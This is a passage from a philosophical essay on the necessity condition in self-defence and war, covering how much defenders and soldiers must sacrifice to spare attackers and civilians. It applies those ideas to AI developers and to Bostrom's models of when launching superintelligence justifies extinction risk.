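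The swimmer is a good example, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Betty saves his life whichever method she chooses, and his fault affects only who bears a small additional harm. The example doesn't show that she could let him drown to avoid a moderate sacrifice, or that she could kill an attacker to avoid one. Someone could accept Fabre's point about small harms and still think that people must sacrifice as much to spare the life of someone at fault as to spare anyone else's.

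Fabre thinks that Quong could accept her general point, but according to Joseph and Pummer, he denies that liability reduces how much others must sacrifice to rescue someone. He has a reason to resist, because if fault reduces the required sacrifice, his account needs a rule for how much. Lazar and McMahan face the same problem in choosing a discount. Quong's account would still improve on theirs in one respect, since it could subtract from the sacrifice that the ordinary duty of rescue requires.

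An attacker's lack of fault could also increase what the defender must sacrifice. In one of Fabre's cases, Albert attacks Betty because he reasonably mistakes her for her twin sister Carla, who has attacked him several times and threatened to kill him. Fabre is inclined to think that Betty must sacrifice more to spare this Albert than to spare a culpable one. Quong counts both men as liable to the same amount of defensive force, so on his view any difference in what Betty must sacrifice would have to come from the duty of rescue.

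In *Activating the Right to Be Rescued*, Hecht (2023) goes further than Fabre, arguing that people should be able to claim rescue only if they had a justification for the action that put them in danger. Otherwise they could arbitrarily control what others owe them, which would conflict with everyone's moral equality. On this view, the right to be rescued could not explain why unnecessary force wrongs a culpable attacker, since he has no justification for his attack.

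Hecht's condition fits the prison fire, since the prisoners did not start it. But it appears to imply that the wounded attacker has no right to an ambulance and the reckless swimmer has no right to a rope. One could still say that Betty ought to help them without owing it to them, but most people would think that a swimmer left to drown had been wronged. Quong responded to Hecht and two other critics in *The Morality of Defensive Force: Replies to Christie, Hecht, and Parry* (2023).

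### When the cost comes from another source

Joseph and Pummer accept that attackers keep a right to be rescued but argue that they also keep something stronger. In their case Conflict, Albert is trying to kill you. Nearby, Betty has fallen onto a track, and a trolley is about to sever her right arm and both her legs. You can press one of two buttons. The first stops Albert by severing his left arm but does nothing for Betty. The second severs both his arms and both his legs and, by a separate mechanism, moves Betty to safety.

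With the second button, Albert would lose three more limbs and Betty would keep three. If his only claim against the extra injury is a claim to rescue, it is as strong as hers. You could then press either button, or perhaps you should toss a coin. Joseph and Pummer think pressing the second button is plainly wrong, and would be wrong even if it saved four of Betty's limbs, because you would be maiming one person to prevent a similar injury to another. The usual ban on using people as means does not explain this, since Albert's injuries do not help Betty.

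Another of their cases bears more directly on how much a defender must give up. Albert is trying to sever Betty's arm while a runaway trolley, which has nothing to do with him, is about to sever her legs. She can stop him by severing his finger, but then she will lose both legs. Or she can press a button that severs his whole arm and separately moves her out of the trolley's path. A duty of rescue would never require her to lose both legs to save someone else's arm, so Quong's account allows her to press the button. Joseph and Pummer think she may not. If they are right, she must lose both legs so that her attacker loses only a finger instead of an arm.

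Albert neither intends nor is responsible for the threat from the trolley, so on their view of what attackers forfeit, he keeps his ordinary right not to be maimed in the course of averting it. They test this by changing Conflict so that Albert is responsible for the danger to Betty as well as the danger to you. Severing all four of his limbs to stop both attacks then seems permissible, though the injuries on each side are the same as before.

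These judgements are convincing, and they make it hard to state the most a defender must sacrifice as a single amount. Betty may make Albert bear heavy losses to spare herself the effects of his attack, but not to spare herself a misfortune he has nothing to do with. Whether a defender must accept a loss therefore depends on its source as well as its size.

Joseph and Pummer consider two ways for Quong to respond. He could say Albert is not liable to the additional injury. But his theory already treats Albert as having forfeited his right against all proportionate harm in self-defence, and losing an arm is proportionate here whether or not the button also stops the trolley. Or he could accept that pressing the button in Conflict is permissible because an attacker's right to be rescued is weaker than an innocent person's. That would be hard to reconcile with his claim that a rescuer must sacrifice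 as much for an attacker as for anyone else.

Their last argument starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that people have a stronger duty to rescue someone nearby. On this view, you might be allowed to save two limbs of a person beside you rather than four limbs of a person far away. If necessity is just a duty of rescue, the same should hold in defence. Suppose a distant man is trying to kill you. You could stop him without hurting him, or you could press a button that stops him by severing all four of his limbs and separately saves two limbs of someone next to you. It is very hard to believe that his distance could make pressing the button permissible. This argument is weaker than the one about the trolley, because Quong could deny that distance matters to rescue, as many philosophers do.

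The simplest repair would be to say that attackers forfeit only their rights against harm that stops their own threats. Joseph and Pummer point out that this would give up the elegant idea that necessity is just a duty of rescue. But the repair would not change Quong's verdicts about Two Options and Attack, because Albert's attack is the only source of danger in those cases.

### Costs that fall before the attack

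A defender can often avoid a fight with less sacrifice if she acts before it starts. In Dangerous Party, Betty learns from a reliable source that if she goes to a party, Albert will assault her and she will be able to survive only by killing him. Missing the party would be about as great a sacrifice as leaving it in Two Options, so the rescue account seems to imply that she must stay at home.

Quong rejects this conclusion because it would imply that a woman who kills her violent husband in self-defence wrongs him if she could have avoided making him angry. It would also imply that a Black American who defends himself against a police officer's unlawful lethal attack wrongs the officer if he could have prevented the attack by submitting to another abusive search. Some precautions such people could take, such as avoiding certain streets or clothes, involve little sacrifice, so a duty based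 only on the size of the sacrifice would require them.

Quong's answer relies on an "interpersonal test", which he adapts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that they ought to pay the ransom because otherwise the child will die. The parents may well have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper cannot demand payment on that basis, because he is the one who will kill the child, without justification, if they refuse. Similarly, Albert cannot tell Betty that she owes it to him to stay at home, because his life will be in danger only if he chooses to attack her.

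Fabre agrees that Betty may go to the party but argues that the test works equally well once she is there. When Albert sees her across the room, he still has to decide whether to walk over, draw a gun and fire it, and he cannot demand that she leave to save him from the consequences of his own choices. Quong replies that the timing matters. Before the party, Albert is not liable to any defensive force, so there is none he could claim to be rescued from. Once he attacks, he is liable, and he can then ask Betty to use the least force she can at a moderate sacrifice to herself.

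Fabre responds with a case of domestic violence. Albert dislikes the picnic that Betty has packed. He punches her, shouts that he will kill her and puts a knife to her throat. She can kill him, or she can knee him in the groin, run to the car and drive home. On Quong's view, Albert has a claim that she should run, since running would require little sacrifice from her. Fabre thinks this cannot be right, because Albert could put down the knife at any moment. Fabre allows that the case is different once an attacker has fired his gun or released a poison and can no longer stop. But many attacks happen in stages, and while such an attack is under way, she thinks the attacker has no better claim than he had beforehand. In her view, Betty does not wrong Albert by killing him in either Two Options or Dangerous Party, though whether she is justified is a further question.

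This argument may excuse too much. If Albert cannot ask Betty to run because he could stop, it is unclear how he can ask her to use a small grenade rather than a large one, since he could avoid both by stopping. Fabre does not think that proportionate harm to a culpable attacker is permissible regardless of necessity, so she would need to explain why the test excuses Betty from leaving but not from choosing the smaller grenade. Quong's appeal to timing avoids this difficulty, but it requires the woman at the picnic to run.

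Fabre makes an exception for attackers who are innocently mistaken. If Betty knows that Albert will take her for her dangerous twin, she wrongs him by going to the party and killing him when he attacks. Staying at home would be a small sacrifice for her and save him from doing something terrible that he might regret for the rest of his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jonas Haeg makes a similar distinction. He thinks that when an attacker is not culpable, the defender's earlier decisions make her defence harder to justify but do not rule it out. When the attacker is culpable, only the options she has when he attacks matter.

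Haeg's view has a surprising consequence when defenders destroy their own gentler options. In the Encyclopedia's example, a victim who could stop a culpable attacker with a Taser smashes the Taser, leaving himself with only a gun. If earlier decisions never matter, shooting the attacker satisfies the necessity condition. Most people would find that hard to accept if the victim smashed the Taser moments before shooting. It is more plausible if he left the Taser at home that morning, particularly if carrying it everywhere would have been a burden. As in Dangerous Party, a precaution that would be easy to take once can seriously restrict a person who has to take it every day.

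### Duties to retreat

Laws about retreat also address whether someone must leave to spare an attacker. The Philosophers' Magazine describes "stand your ground" laws as abandoning the necessity condition. Under these laws, a person who could avoid a threat by crossing the street has no legal duty to do so.

On Quong's account, the answer to that example depends on when she could cross. If a man looks likely to attack but has not begun, she is in the same position as Betty before the party and owes him no detour. This supports Margaret Raymond's complaint that retreat duties let bullies decide where other people may go. If he has already attacked and she can still cross safely, she must cross rather than kill him. A stand-your-ground law therefore permits some killings that, in Quong's view, wrong the attacker, but it is right to let people walk where they like before an attack begins.

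The traditional duty to retreat is less demanding than Quong's account in one way. Hawaii's version applies only if the defender can retreat "with complete safety", whereas the moderate sacrifice Quong requires could include a twisted ankle or a bruise. Fabre's view is the most favourable to people who stand their ground against culpable attackers, since on her view they do not wrong those attackers. But a defender often cannot tell whether a stranger is malicious, deluded or mistaken about her, which gives lawmakers a separate reason to require retreat.

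If a defender wrongly refuses to retreat, her attacker might seem to gain a right to fight back. The University of Reading's *Retreating from Necessity* calls this possibility troubling, because violence that began as aggression would become permissible self-defence. The rescue account has a possible answer, which Fabre attributes to Helen Frowe. Someone who breaches a duty that applies only when fulfilling it requires little sacrifice may be liable only to a small amount of force. Betty, the defender, would then wrong her attacker, Albert, by staying to kill him, but he would not be permitted to kill her to prevent it. Fabre finds this ad hoc because it makes Betty's liability depend on whether her act counts as a killing or a failure to rescue, even though she would be shooting him in either case.

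### Attackers' duties to bear costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes another alternative to discounting, which grounds the necessity requirement in duties to bear costs. This suggests starting from what an attacker owes rather than from what he can claim. The Encyclopedia also describes a broad notion of liability that works this way, under which a person is liable to a harm if he has a duty to bear it, just as someone can be liable to pay tax without having forfeited anything.

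On an account of this kind, how much the defender must sacrifice would depend on where the attacker's duty ends. In Ledge, Villain surely has a duty to accept a broken leg if that is the only way to spare Victim both death and a broken arm, so Victim need not jump. A would-be murderer has no duty to die to save his victim from a bruise, so she must accept the bruise. Between these cases, the size of the sacrifice depends on how demanding the attacker's duty is, which the idea alone does not determine.

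Starting from the attacker's duty would make some of the objections to Quong easier to accommodate. A culpable attacker could have a duty to bear more than a mistaken attacker, which would fit Fabre's judgement about fault. An attacker's duty could also cover the costs of his own attack but not those of an unrelated trolley, which would fit Joseph and Pummer's judgement about Betty's legs.

### Whether a culpable attacker has any claim at all

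Steinhoff thinks a defender owes a culpable attacker no sacrifice. In his example, Frank tries to kill you because he dislikes your nose. You could stop him just as easily with a taser, but you shoot him in the chest. Steinhoff thinks your act is unjustified but doesn't wrong Frank, because Frank cannot complain of treatment he was ready to inflict on you. If the attacker is instead Mary, who is hallucinating because someone drugged her, Steinhoff thinks you have wronged her, because she can truthfully say that in her right mind she would not have used unnecessary force against you.

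On Steinhoff's view, shooting Frank is unjustified even though he has no right against it, because defenders make mistakes. The person who looks like Frank may turn out to be Mary, and a rule against unnecessary force makes it less likely that a defender will needlessly kill someone innocent. The rule therefore exists for the sake of innocent people, though it also protects the guilty. One difficulty for views of this type, raised in the Encyclopedia, is that even a guilty person seems to be wronged when someone knowingly harms him for no purpose.

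Steinhoff's version of the necessity condition, which he bases on German law, is very favourable to defenders. A defender must choose the mildest method that offers an immediate and conclusive defence. If no method offers that, she must choose the mildest of the most effective ones. She may choose a gentler, riskier method, but she never has to accept additional danger for a culpable attacker's sake, and she has no duty to retreat from him.

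Steinhoff supports this with a case in which a defender is practically certain to survive if she uses lethal force and has a 99 per cent chance of surviving if she uses a taser. If defenders had to use the taser, one innocent person would die in every hundred such attacks. Most philosophers think a person may kill a hundred culpable attackers if that is the only way to save her life. Steinhoff asks why she may not then kill one attacker to remove a 1 per cent risk of death.

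Lazar has a good reply. If a hundred people attack together and any survivor would kill the defender, she has to kill all of them to survive. But if a single man attacks and she has a taser, killing him instead of using it reduces her risk of death by only one percentage point. Steinhoff adds that if the same man attacked every day, the taser would eventually fail her. After a hundred days, her chance of having died would be about 63 per cent. But killing him on the first day would prevent all the later attacks, so the benefit would be much greater than one percentage point, and Lazar's formula could allow it.

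Steinhoff's own reason for the necessity condition also raises a problem for his view. Suppose that two in every hundred people who appear to be culpable attackers are really like Mary. If every defender shot to kill, a hundred attacks would lead to the deaths of two innocent attackers and save one innocent defender. One might expect a rule meant to protect the innocent to favour the taser. Steinhoff can answer that the rule requires each person to take fair precautions rather than aiming to minimise the total number of innocent deaths, and that the defender is innocent too.

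Steinhoff thinks defenders owe more to attackers they know to be innocent. Such defenders must retreat if they can, and they may have to accept some damage to their property or other interests, but they need not risk life or limb. He says that if a hundred innocent people were trying to cut off his arm, and he could save it only by killing all of them, he would be permitted to do so.

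## How much must be given up to spare people who pose no threat

A defender must accept larger losses to spare a bystander than to spare an attacker, because only the attacker's conduct gives his victim a reason to discount his injuries. In one of McMahan's cases, a woman can stop a would-be murderer either by breaking his arm or by a method that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She must break his arm, although a broken finger is the smaller injury.

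A defender must also accept some danger to herself. Suppose two people are trying to murder her. If she kills both, she has a 99 per cent chance of surviving and will suffer a minor injury. If she incapacitates them harmlessly, she will certainly escape unhurt, but a bystander will die. McMahan thinks she must kill the attackers and take the 1 per cent risk. Killing the bystander would not be the lesser evil, because his death would be about as bad as hers. The same reasoning would apply if killing the attackers gave her only an even chance of surviving, or if she could survive only by killing the bystander. She can therefore be required to give up her own life rather than kill a bystander.

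A bystander's protection is not absolute. McMahan thinks that if the woman can avoid killing her attacker only by painfully bruising a bystander, she should do so, just as she would have to accept such a bruise herself.

Sparing bystanders sometimes means a greater risk for the people who need rescue. In McMahan's case of the hundred victims, the rescuer must kill ten attackers for a 99 per cent chance of saving all hundred, rather than kill one attacker and two bystanders to be certain of saving them. The sacrifice is an expected loss of one life (a 1 per cent chance of losing a hundred), whereas the other option certainly kills two bystanders. If the chance of success fell to 90 per cent, the expected loss would be ten lives, and it would be much less obvious that the rescuer must spare the bystanders.

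### How much risk soldiers must take

Soldiers often have to choose between their own safety and that of civilians. In 1999 NATO pilots over Kosovo flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, which made their bombing less accurate and killed more civilians. McMahan (2010) argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that this was wrong because it gave the pilots' safety almost absolute priority.

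The best-known defence of giving soldiers some priority came in 2005 from Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised an Israeli military college, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, Luban (2011) reports that they ranked soldiers' safety below that of civilians who are citizens of the state or under its effective control, but above that of other civilians. They reasoned that the state has a duty to protect a soldier, who is "a citizen in uniform", but has no such duty to foreigners in territory it does not control.

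In 2009 Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered with a series of cases. In each, Hezbollah has seized an Israeli kibbutz, and Israeli soldiers must retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argued that neither the civilians' nationality nor their opinions could change how much risk the soldiers should take to avoid killing them.

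Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that Margalit and Walzer had misstated their view. They said the kibbutz was under Israel's effective control, so all four cases called for police action, in which no collateral damage is legitimate. Elsewhere, they argued, an army should take burdensome steps to spare civilians, such as the more than 150,000 warning calls Israel had made in Gaza, but it need not endanger its soldiers. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. They added that some people stay behind after a warning because they are ill or caring for someone who is. To spare them, an army has to find out whether anyone remains, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

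In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) later argued that a state must be able to justify to each soldier every danger he faces. They think protecting citizens from terrorists justifies the ordinary risks of a mission. But once the army has warned the terrorists' neighbours and most have left, they think it is "excessive" to make soldiers take the further risk of picking out terrorists from those who remain. They also think Walzer's demand for "some risk" is too vague to guide an army, since each commander would interpret it differently.

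In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, Walzer (2016) accepts that the phrase is imprecise but thinks philosophers cannot offer anything better. He points out that Kasher and Yadlin accept proportionality, which will sometimes rule out the attack that is safest for the soldiers and leave only more dangerous ones. If they said that the army should then call off the attack, they would have to explain why it should do that rather than ask its soldiers to take a greater risk, since they also hold that the state must protect its citizens.

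McMahan argues that a state's duty to its soldiers cannot permit them to endanger others. If his mother sent him on a dangerous errand and told him to protect himself even at bystanders' expense, her duty to protect him would not entitle him to hurt them. He also argues that if a cost is too great for a state to impose on its own citizens for their defence, it is too great to impose on foreigners.

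McMahan's own view is that a soldier who can save himself only by killing an innocent person as a side effect must let himself be killed, because soldiers have taken on a job that involves risk and killing is generally worse than letting someone die. He allows an exception when soldiers' survival is needed to win a just war and will reduce the number of innocent people wrongfully killed. Iddo Porat's *Preferring One's Own Civilians* argues against making soldiers bear most of the risk, on the ground that everyone is permitted to defend themselves. But that permission does not ordinarily extend to killing a bystander, as the case of the woman facing two murderers shows.

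### Luban's ratio and Article 57

When a tactic is safer for soldiers but riskier for civilians, Luban proposes comparing the risk it adds for civilians with the risk it spares the soldiers. He calls the result the "risk transfer ratio". He applies it to Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside, although this gave any Germans there a chance to shoot him.

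Luban supposes that shouting gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury if Germans are in the cellar, and that Germans are in only one cellar in ten, with civilians in the rest. Shouting then carries a 5 per cent risk for Richards. Any civilians inside will certainly be hurt if he stays silent, so Luban puts the ratio of their risk to his at 20 to 1. Allowing for the one cellar in ten without civilians would lower the ratio to 18 to 1, but if each of the others held a family of four, it would rise to 72 to 1.

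Luban thinks soldiers must never choose a tactic with a ratio above one, because that would treat their lives as worth more than civilians' lives. Since soldiers create the danger and their profession involves risk, they may have to accept a ratio well below one. The size of the risk matters too. He thinks a 5 per cent risk may be reasonable to ask of Richards, but that 50 per cent would be too much.

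The other writers would disagree about when a soldier at such a cellar in enemy territory must shout. Kasher and Yadlin would not require it if shouting added to the danger of his mission. Walzer would require it if the risk was modest. McMahan's principle seems to require it even at a 50 per cent risk, if the soldier would otherwise kill a family.

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol does not specify how much danger a soldier must accept to spare civilians. It requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to check that their targets are military, and to take "all feasible precautions" in their choice of weapons and tactics to minimise harm to civilians, but it does not define "feasible". During the negotiations, some delegations wanted the word to take account of the success of military operations, a reading the Red Cross commentary rejects as too broad. Attackers must also give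 warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The article makes no distinction between a state's own civilians and the enemy's, which counts against Kasher and Yadlin's ranking as a reading of the law.

Luban argues that the proportionality rule implies that an army may not cause more than one additional civilian death for each soldier it saves, though the treaty does not state this. An army could object that its soldiers are also military assets, whose survival helps to win the war. Luban calls this double counting. An army can order a soldier to his death as an asset, and his life as a person counts the same as anyone else's. McMahan's exception seems a better way to handle the point, because it counts the innocent people a soldier's survival would save,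 and only once.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

People sometimes say that soldiers who hold back from bombing a house are taking risks to "protect" enemy civilians. McMahan objects that protecting people is different from not killing them. The difference can be put in terms of two costs that Barry and Øverland distinguish in *Responding to Global Poverty*. The "required cost" is the most a person has a duty to bear for some purpose, and the "necessary cost" is what achieving that purpose would take. A person has a duty to act only if the necessary cost is no greater than the required cost.

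Suppose poison is leaking from a factory towards a village, and stopping it would take half of one person's savings. She must surely pay if she owns the factory, but she may not have to if she is a neighbour who had nothing to do with the leak. Stopping it costs the same in both cases, but the most she can be required to pay is much higher if she is the owner. Barry and Øverland hold that people have to make only a moderate sacrifice to help others in severe need, and a greater one if they do or enable harm. A person who has already caused harm may also have to make a large sacrifice to repair it, since someone who breaks an innocent person's limb owes much more than an apology.

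Enabling harm falls between doing harm and allowing it. Barry and Øverland's examples of enabling include supplying governments and private actors with the means to hurt people. On this classification, a developer whose AI system malfunctions and kills people does harm, one whose system helps a terrorist build a weapon enables harm, and one who delays a cure allows harm. A developer would have to give up the most to avoid the malfunction and the least to avoid the delay.

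Developers might reply that a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway. Barry and Øverland argue that people who contribute to a harm without making a difference to whether it occurs have less stringent responsibilities than those who do make a difference, but much more stringent ones than people who play no part. If they are right, competition reduces what a developer must sacrifice, but the developer still owes more than an outsider would.

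### How much more a caused death should count

One way to make the distinction precise is to count each death an act causes as *k* times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. An act that causes *C* deaths and prevents *P* deaths is then justified only if *P* is greater than *k* × *C*. If *k* is 1, the act must prevent more deaths than it causes. If *k* is 10, an act that kills one person must save more than ten.

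Common moral judgements limit *k* only loosely. McMahan thinks soldiers may not kill bystanders to save an equal or slightly larger number of their fellow citizens, so *k* must be noticeably more than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also supports this, since it requires a "substantial disparity" for a lesser-evil justification. Most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, which puts *k* below 5.

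The case of the hundred victims gives another estimate of *k*, but it depends on *d*, the weight of an attacker's death. Killing all ten attackers has a moral weight of 10*d* + 1, where the 1 is the expected loss among the victims. Killing one attacker and two bystanders has a weight of *d* + 2*k*. If *d* is 0.2, McMahan's verdict holds only if *k* is more than 1.4. If *d* is 0.05, the verdict holds even when *k* is 1, so it provides no evidence that caused deaths count for more.

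People disagree about *k* partly because they disagree about whether causing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. A strict consequentialist sets *k* at 1, and someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong must set it at infinity. McMahan quotes Kasher and Yadlin as holding that a state's decision to let its citizens die, when it can and should protect them, is "tantamount to a decision to kill them". For states, that would remove the moral difference between killing and letting die. McMahan objects that they simply assume a state's duty to protect its citizens comes before its duty not to kill other people.

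Even someone who accepts the distinction may need different values of *k* in different cases. Luban cites cross-cultural surveys in which people were less willing to approve of sacrificing one life to save five when the rescuer had to commit more acts of physical violence. McMahan thinks it is more than merely excusable for a parent to save her child, even if doing so unavoidably kills one bystander or perhaps two. For her, *k* would be less than 1, though McMahan is unsure how to explain this.

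Harm to people who pose no threat may also carry less weight when they stand to gain from the defence. Suppose a government is holding a hundred civilians and will kill fifty of them at random. Soldiers can prevent this, but they must use either a method that will kill five of the hundred or one that will kill five neutral civilians elsewhere. McMahan thinks they should choose the first, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, while the neutral civilians have nothing to gain.

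McMahan counts a person as an "expected beneficiary" of a war only if the war reduces her overall risk of harm. An expected increase in her wealth is not enough. By the same test, a dying patient could be an expected beneficiary of risky AI if it offered her a good chance of a cure. A healthy person who expected only a higher income would be a bystander, even if her income matters in other ways.

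The value of *k* would greatly affect decisions about AI. Suppose developing AI faster would bring cures sooner but add a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is eight million deaths. If *k* is 1, the cures would have to prevent more than eight million deaths to compensate. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, this is equivalent to preventing every death in the world for about 47 days. If *k* is 5, the equivalent is about 235 days. This calculation leaves out how long each person would otherwise have lived, and it treats a small chance of killing everyone as equivalent to a certainty of killing eight million, an equivalence many people would reject.

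### Whose losses a developer may count

People may give their own lives extra weight in some choices. McMahan accepts that a person may save herself, or her child, rather than two strangers. But he thinks she generally may not save herself if doing so would mean killing even one innocent person. Luban adds that only the person whose life is at stake may give it this extra weight, so an officer at headquarters who decides how much risk his troops should take has no such reason to favour them.

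A company that fears losing profits has a much weaker case than a person in danger of death. Its owners may not kill a bystander to protect their income, and forming a company does not permit them to. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* counts corporations among the groups that must meet the necessity condition as a whole, so a company could not excuse an unnecessary risk by showing that each employee had acted reasonably.

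A developer may want to keep its lead over competitors for safety as well as profit, believing that if it slows down, a less careful rival will build the same system and endanger more people. It could then argue, as McMahan does for soldiers in a just war, that protecting its lead will save innocent lives. But this argument is about losses to other people, and the developer would need evidence that its lead makes them safer.

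A developer also cannot justify imposing risks by pointing to its investors' impatience. Luban rejects a similar argument about governments whose voters will not tolerate military casualties. If that argument worked, the less a country was willing to sacrifice, the more foreign civilians its army would be permitted to kill.

Patients' losses are much more serious, since many of them will die without a cure. But a developer may not treat those losses as its own. McMahan holds that someone defending another person may generally cause no more harm to bystanders than that person could cause in self-defence. A dying patient may not kill a bystander to get a cure, so a developer may not do so for her. If the cure would save a million patients, the developer can appeal to the number of lives, as the person at the switch in the trolley problem does. The developer then counts each patient's life once,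 without the extra weight she could give it herself, and counts each death it might cause *k* times.

Unlike a developer that chooses to wait, a government that stops a willing developer from releasing a cure is preventing a rescue, which may be closer to enabling harm than to allowing it. If so, the patients would have a stronger complaint against the government, and there would be a weaker case for giving extra weight to the deaths that the release could cause. But a police officer who stops an ambulance from driving along a crowded pavement also prevents a rescue, and few people would say she killed the patient.

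## The case that forgone years of life justify large AI risks

If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could stop ageing, everyone alive would be like a patient waiting for a cure. Bostrom uses this possibility to argue in detail for accepting large AI risks. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and works out when superintelligence should arrive to give them the longest and best lives.

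### Surgery and Russian roulette

Several writers have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a man playing Russian roulette would be safe if he put the gun down, whereas humanity has no safe alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity.

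Bostrom therefore compares developing AI to heart surgery. An untreated patient will probably survive any given day, but the danger adds up. An operation concentrates the danger in a single day and offers many healthy years if it succeeds. A one in ten chance of death sounds intolerable to a healthy person, but a patient with months to live might gladly accept it. He might also wait a little if a better surgeon were on the way. In Bostrom's models, the ordinary death rate corresponds to the heart disease, the chance that AI kills everyone to the surgical risk, and safety research to the better surgeon.

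### The go/no-go threshold

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Let *x* be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. Let *m*₀ be the chance of dying in a given year (the mortality hazard) without superintelligence, and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch.

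If the hazard never changes, average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 1/40 means 40 more years. Never launching therefore gives each person *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality, and launching gives (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom puts average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation treatments would give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate, about 0.07 per cent a year, implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a year of life is equally good before and after, launching superintelligence would increase average remaining life as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below 97 per cent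 (1 − 40/1,400).

He also considers a much smaller gain, in which superintelligence does not treat ageing and extends remaining life only from 40 years to 60. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

These thresholds give a year of life that the launch takes away the same weight as a year it adds. Suppose instead that a year taken away counts five times as much (a *k* of 5). If a catastrophe would take 40 years from each person and a success would add 1,360, the threshold falls only from 97 per cent to 87 per cent. But if a success would add just 20 years, it falls from 33 per cent to 9 per cent. The argument can therefore withstand a fairly strong objection to causing death, provided that superintelligence would cure ageing.

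### When waiting stops paying

In practice, people could also launch later, after more safety research. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and suppose research reduces that risk at a relative rate *r* per year. If *r* is about 0.1, a risk of 50 per cent falls to about 45 per cent after one year and about 40 per cent after two.

Consider what one more year of waiting does for the average person. It improves her chance of surviving the launch by *rP*, and surviving is worth 1/*m*₁ years. She also lives an ordinary year in the meantime. But she has a chance *m*₀ of dying during that year, in which case she loses a prospect worth (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years. Waiting stops paying when the gains no longer exceed the loss. Multiplying both sides by *m*₁ gives the condition for launching:

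*rP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*).

Solving for *P* gives (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). With *r* = 0.1 and *m*₀ = 1/40, this is about 19 per cent. People should launch at once if the risk is below that level, and otherwise wait until it falls that far.

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's model recommends launching immediately if the initial risk is 5 per cent, after eight months if it is 20 per cent, and after 9.4 years if it is 50 per cent. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the recommended waits at 20 and 50 per cent are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, the model recommends launching immediately even at 50 per cent, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The model recommends long waits only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. At an initial risk of 99 per cent, with research removing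 0.1 per cent a year, the recommended wait is 58 years.

### How many people would die during a delay

The timing results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, 2.5 per cent of the population would die in the first year of a delay, more than three times the actual share. If today's death rate of 0.75 per cent replaces that figure in the launch condition, the risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the wait then grows from eight months to about eleven years for an initial risk of 20 per cent, and from 9.4 years to about twenty for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

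The two death rates differ because the chance of dying rises steeply with age. The world's population is fairly young, so most people now alive will die decades from now. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. In the model, 22 per cent of people die during a ten-year delay, compared with about 7 per cent at today's rate. This doesn't affect the go/no-go threshold, which depends only on average remaining lifespan.

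For long delays, however, 6 per cent is too low, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, and the launch condition depends on the rate at launch. If that rate were 1 per cent, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to about 8 per cent, and the eleven-year wait would shorten to about nine years. So 6 per cent is nearly right for a delay of a year or two, and the right figure for a delay of decades is between 6 and 19 per cent. For a government that also counted children born during the delay, the figure would stay closer to 6 per cent, because births would keep the population young.

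### Impatience and the diminishing value of extra years

One of Bostrom's refinements is a discount rate, which gives a year of life less weight the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, and the go/no-go threshold drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The choice of 1,400 years also makes little difference, since a life expectancy of a billion years would be worth about 33 years too.

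If life after the launch would be twice as good, the threshold rises again, to about 72 per cent. Discounting can then favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

Extra years may also matter less to people who already have many. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He models this diminishing value by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. With all three refinements, the go/no-go threshold is about 61 per cent.

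That estimate may understate most people's caution. Leaving discounting aside, someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that too. Estimates from choices about ordinary lifespans may also be a poor guide to how people would value centuries of life.

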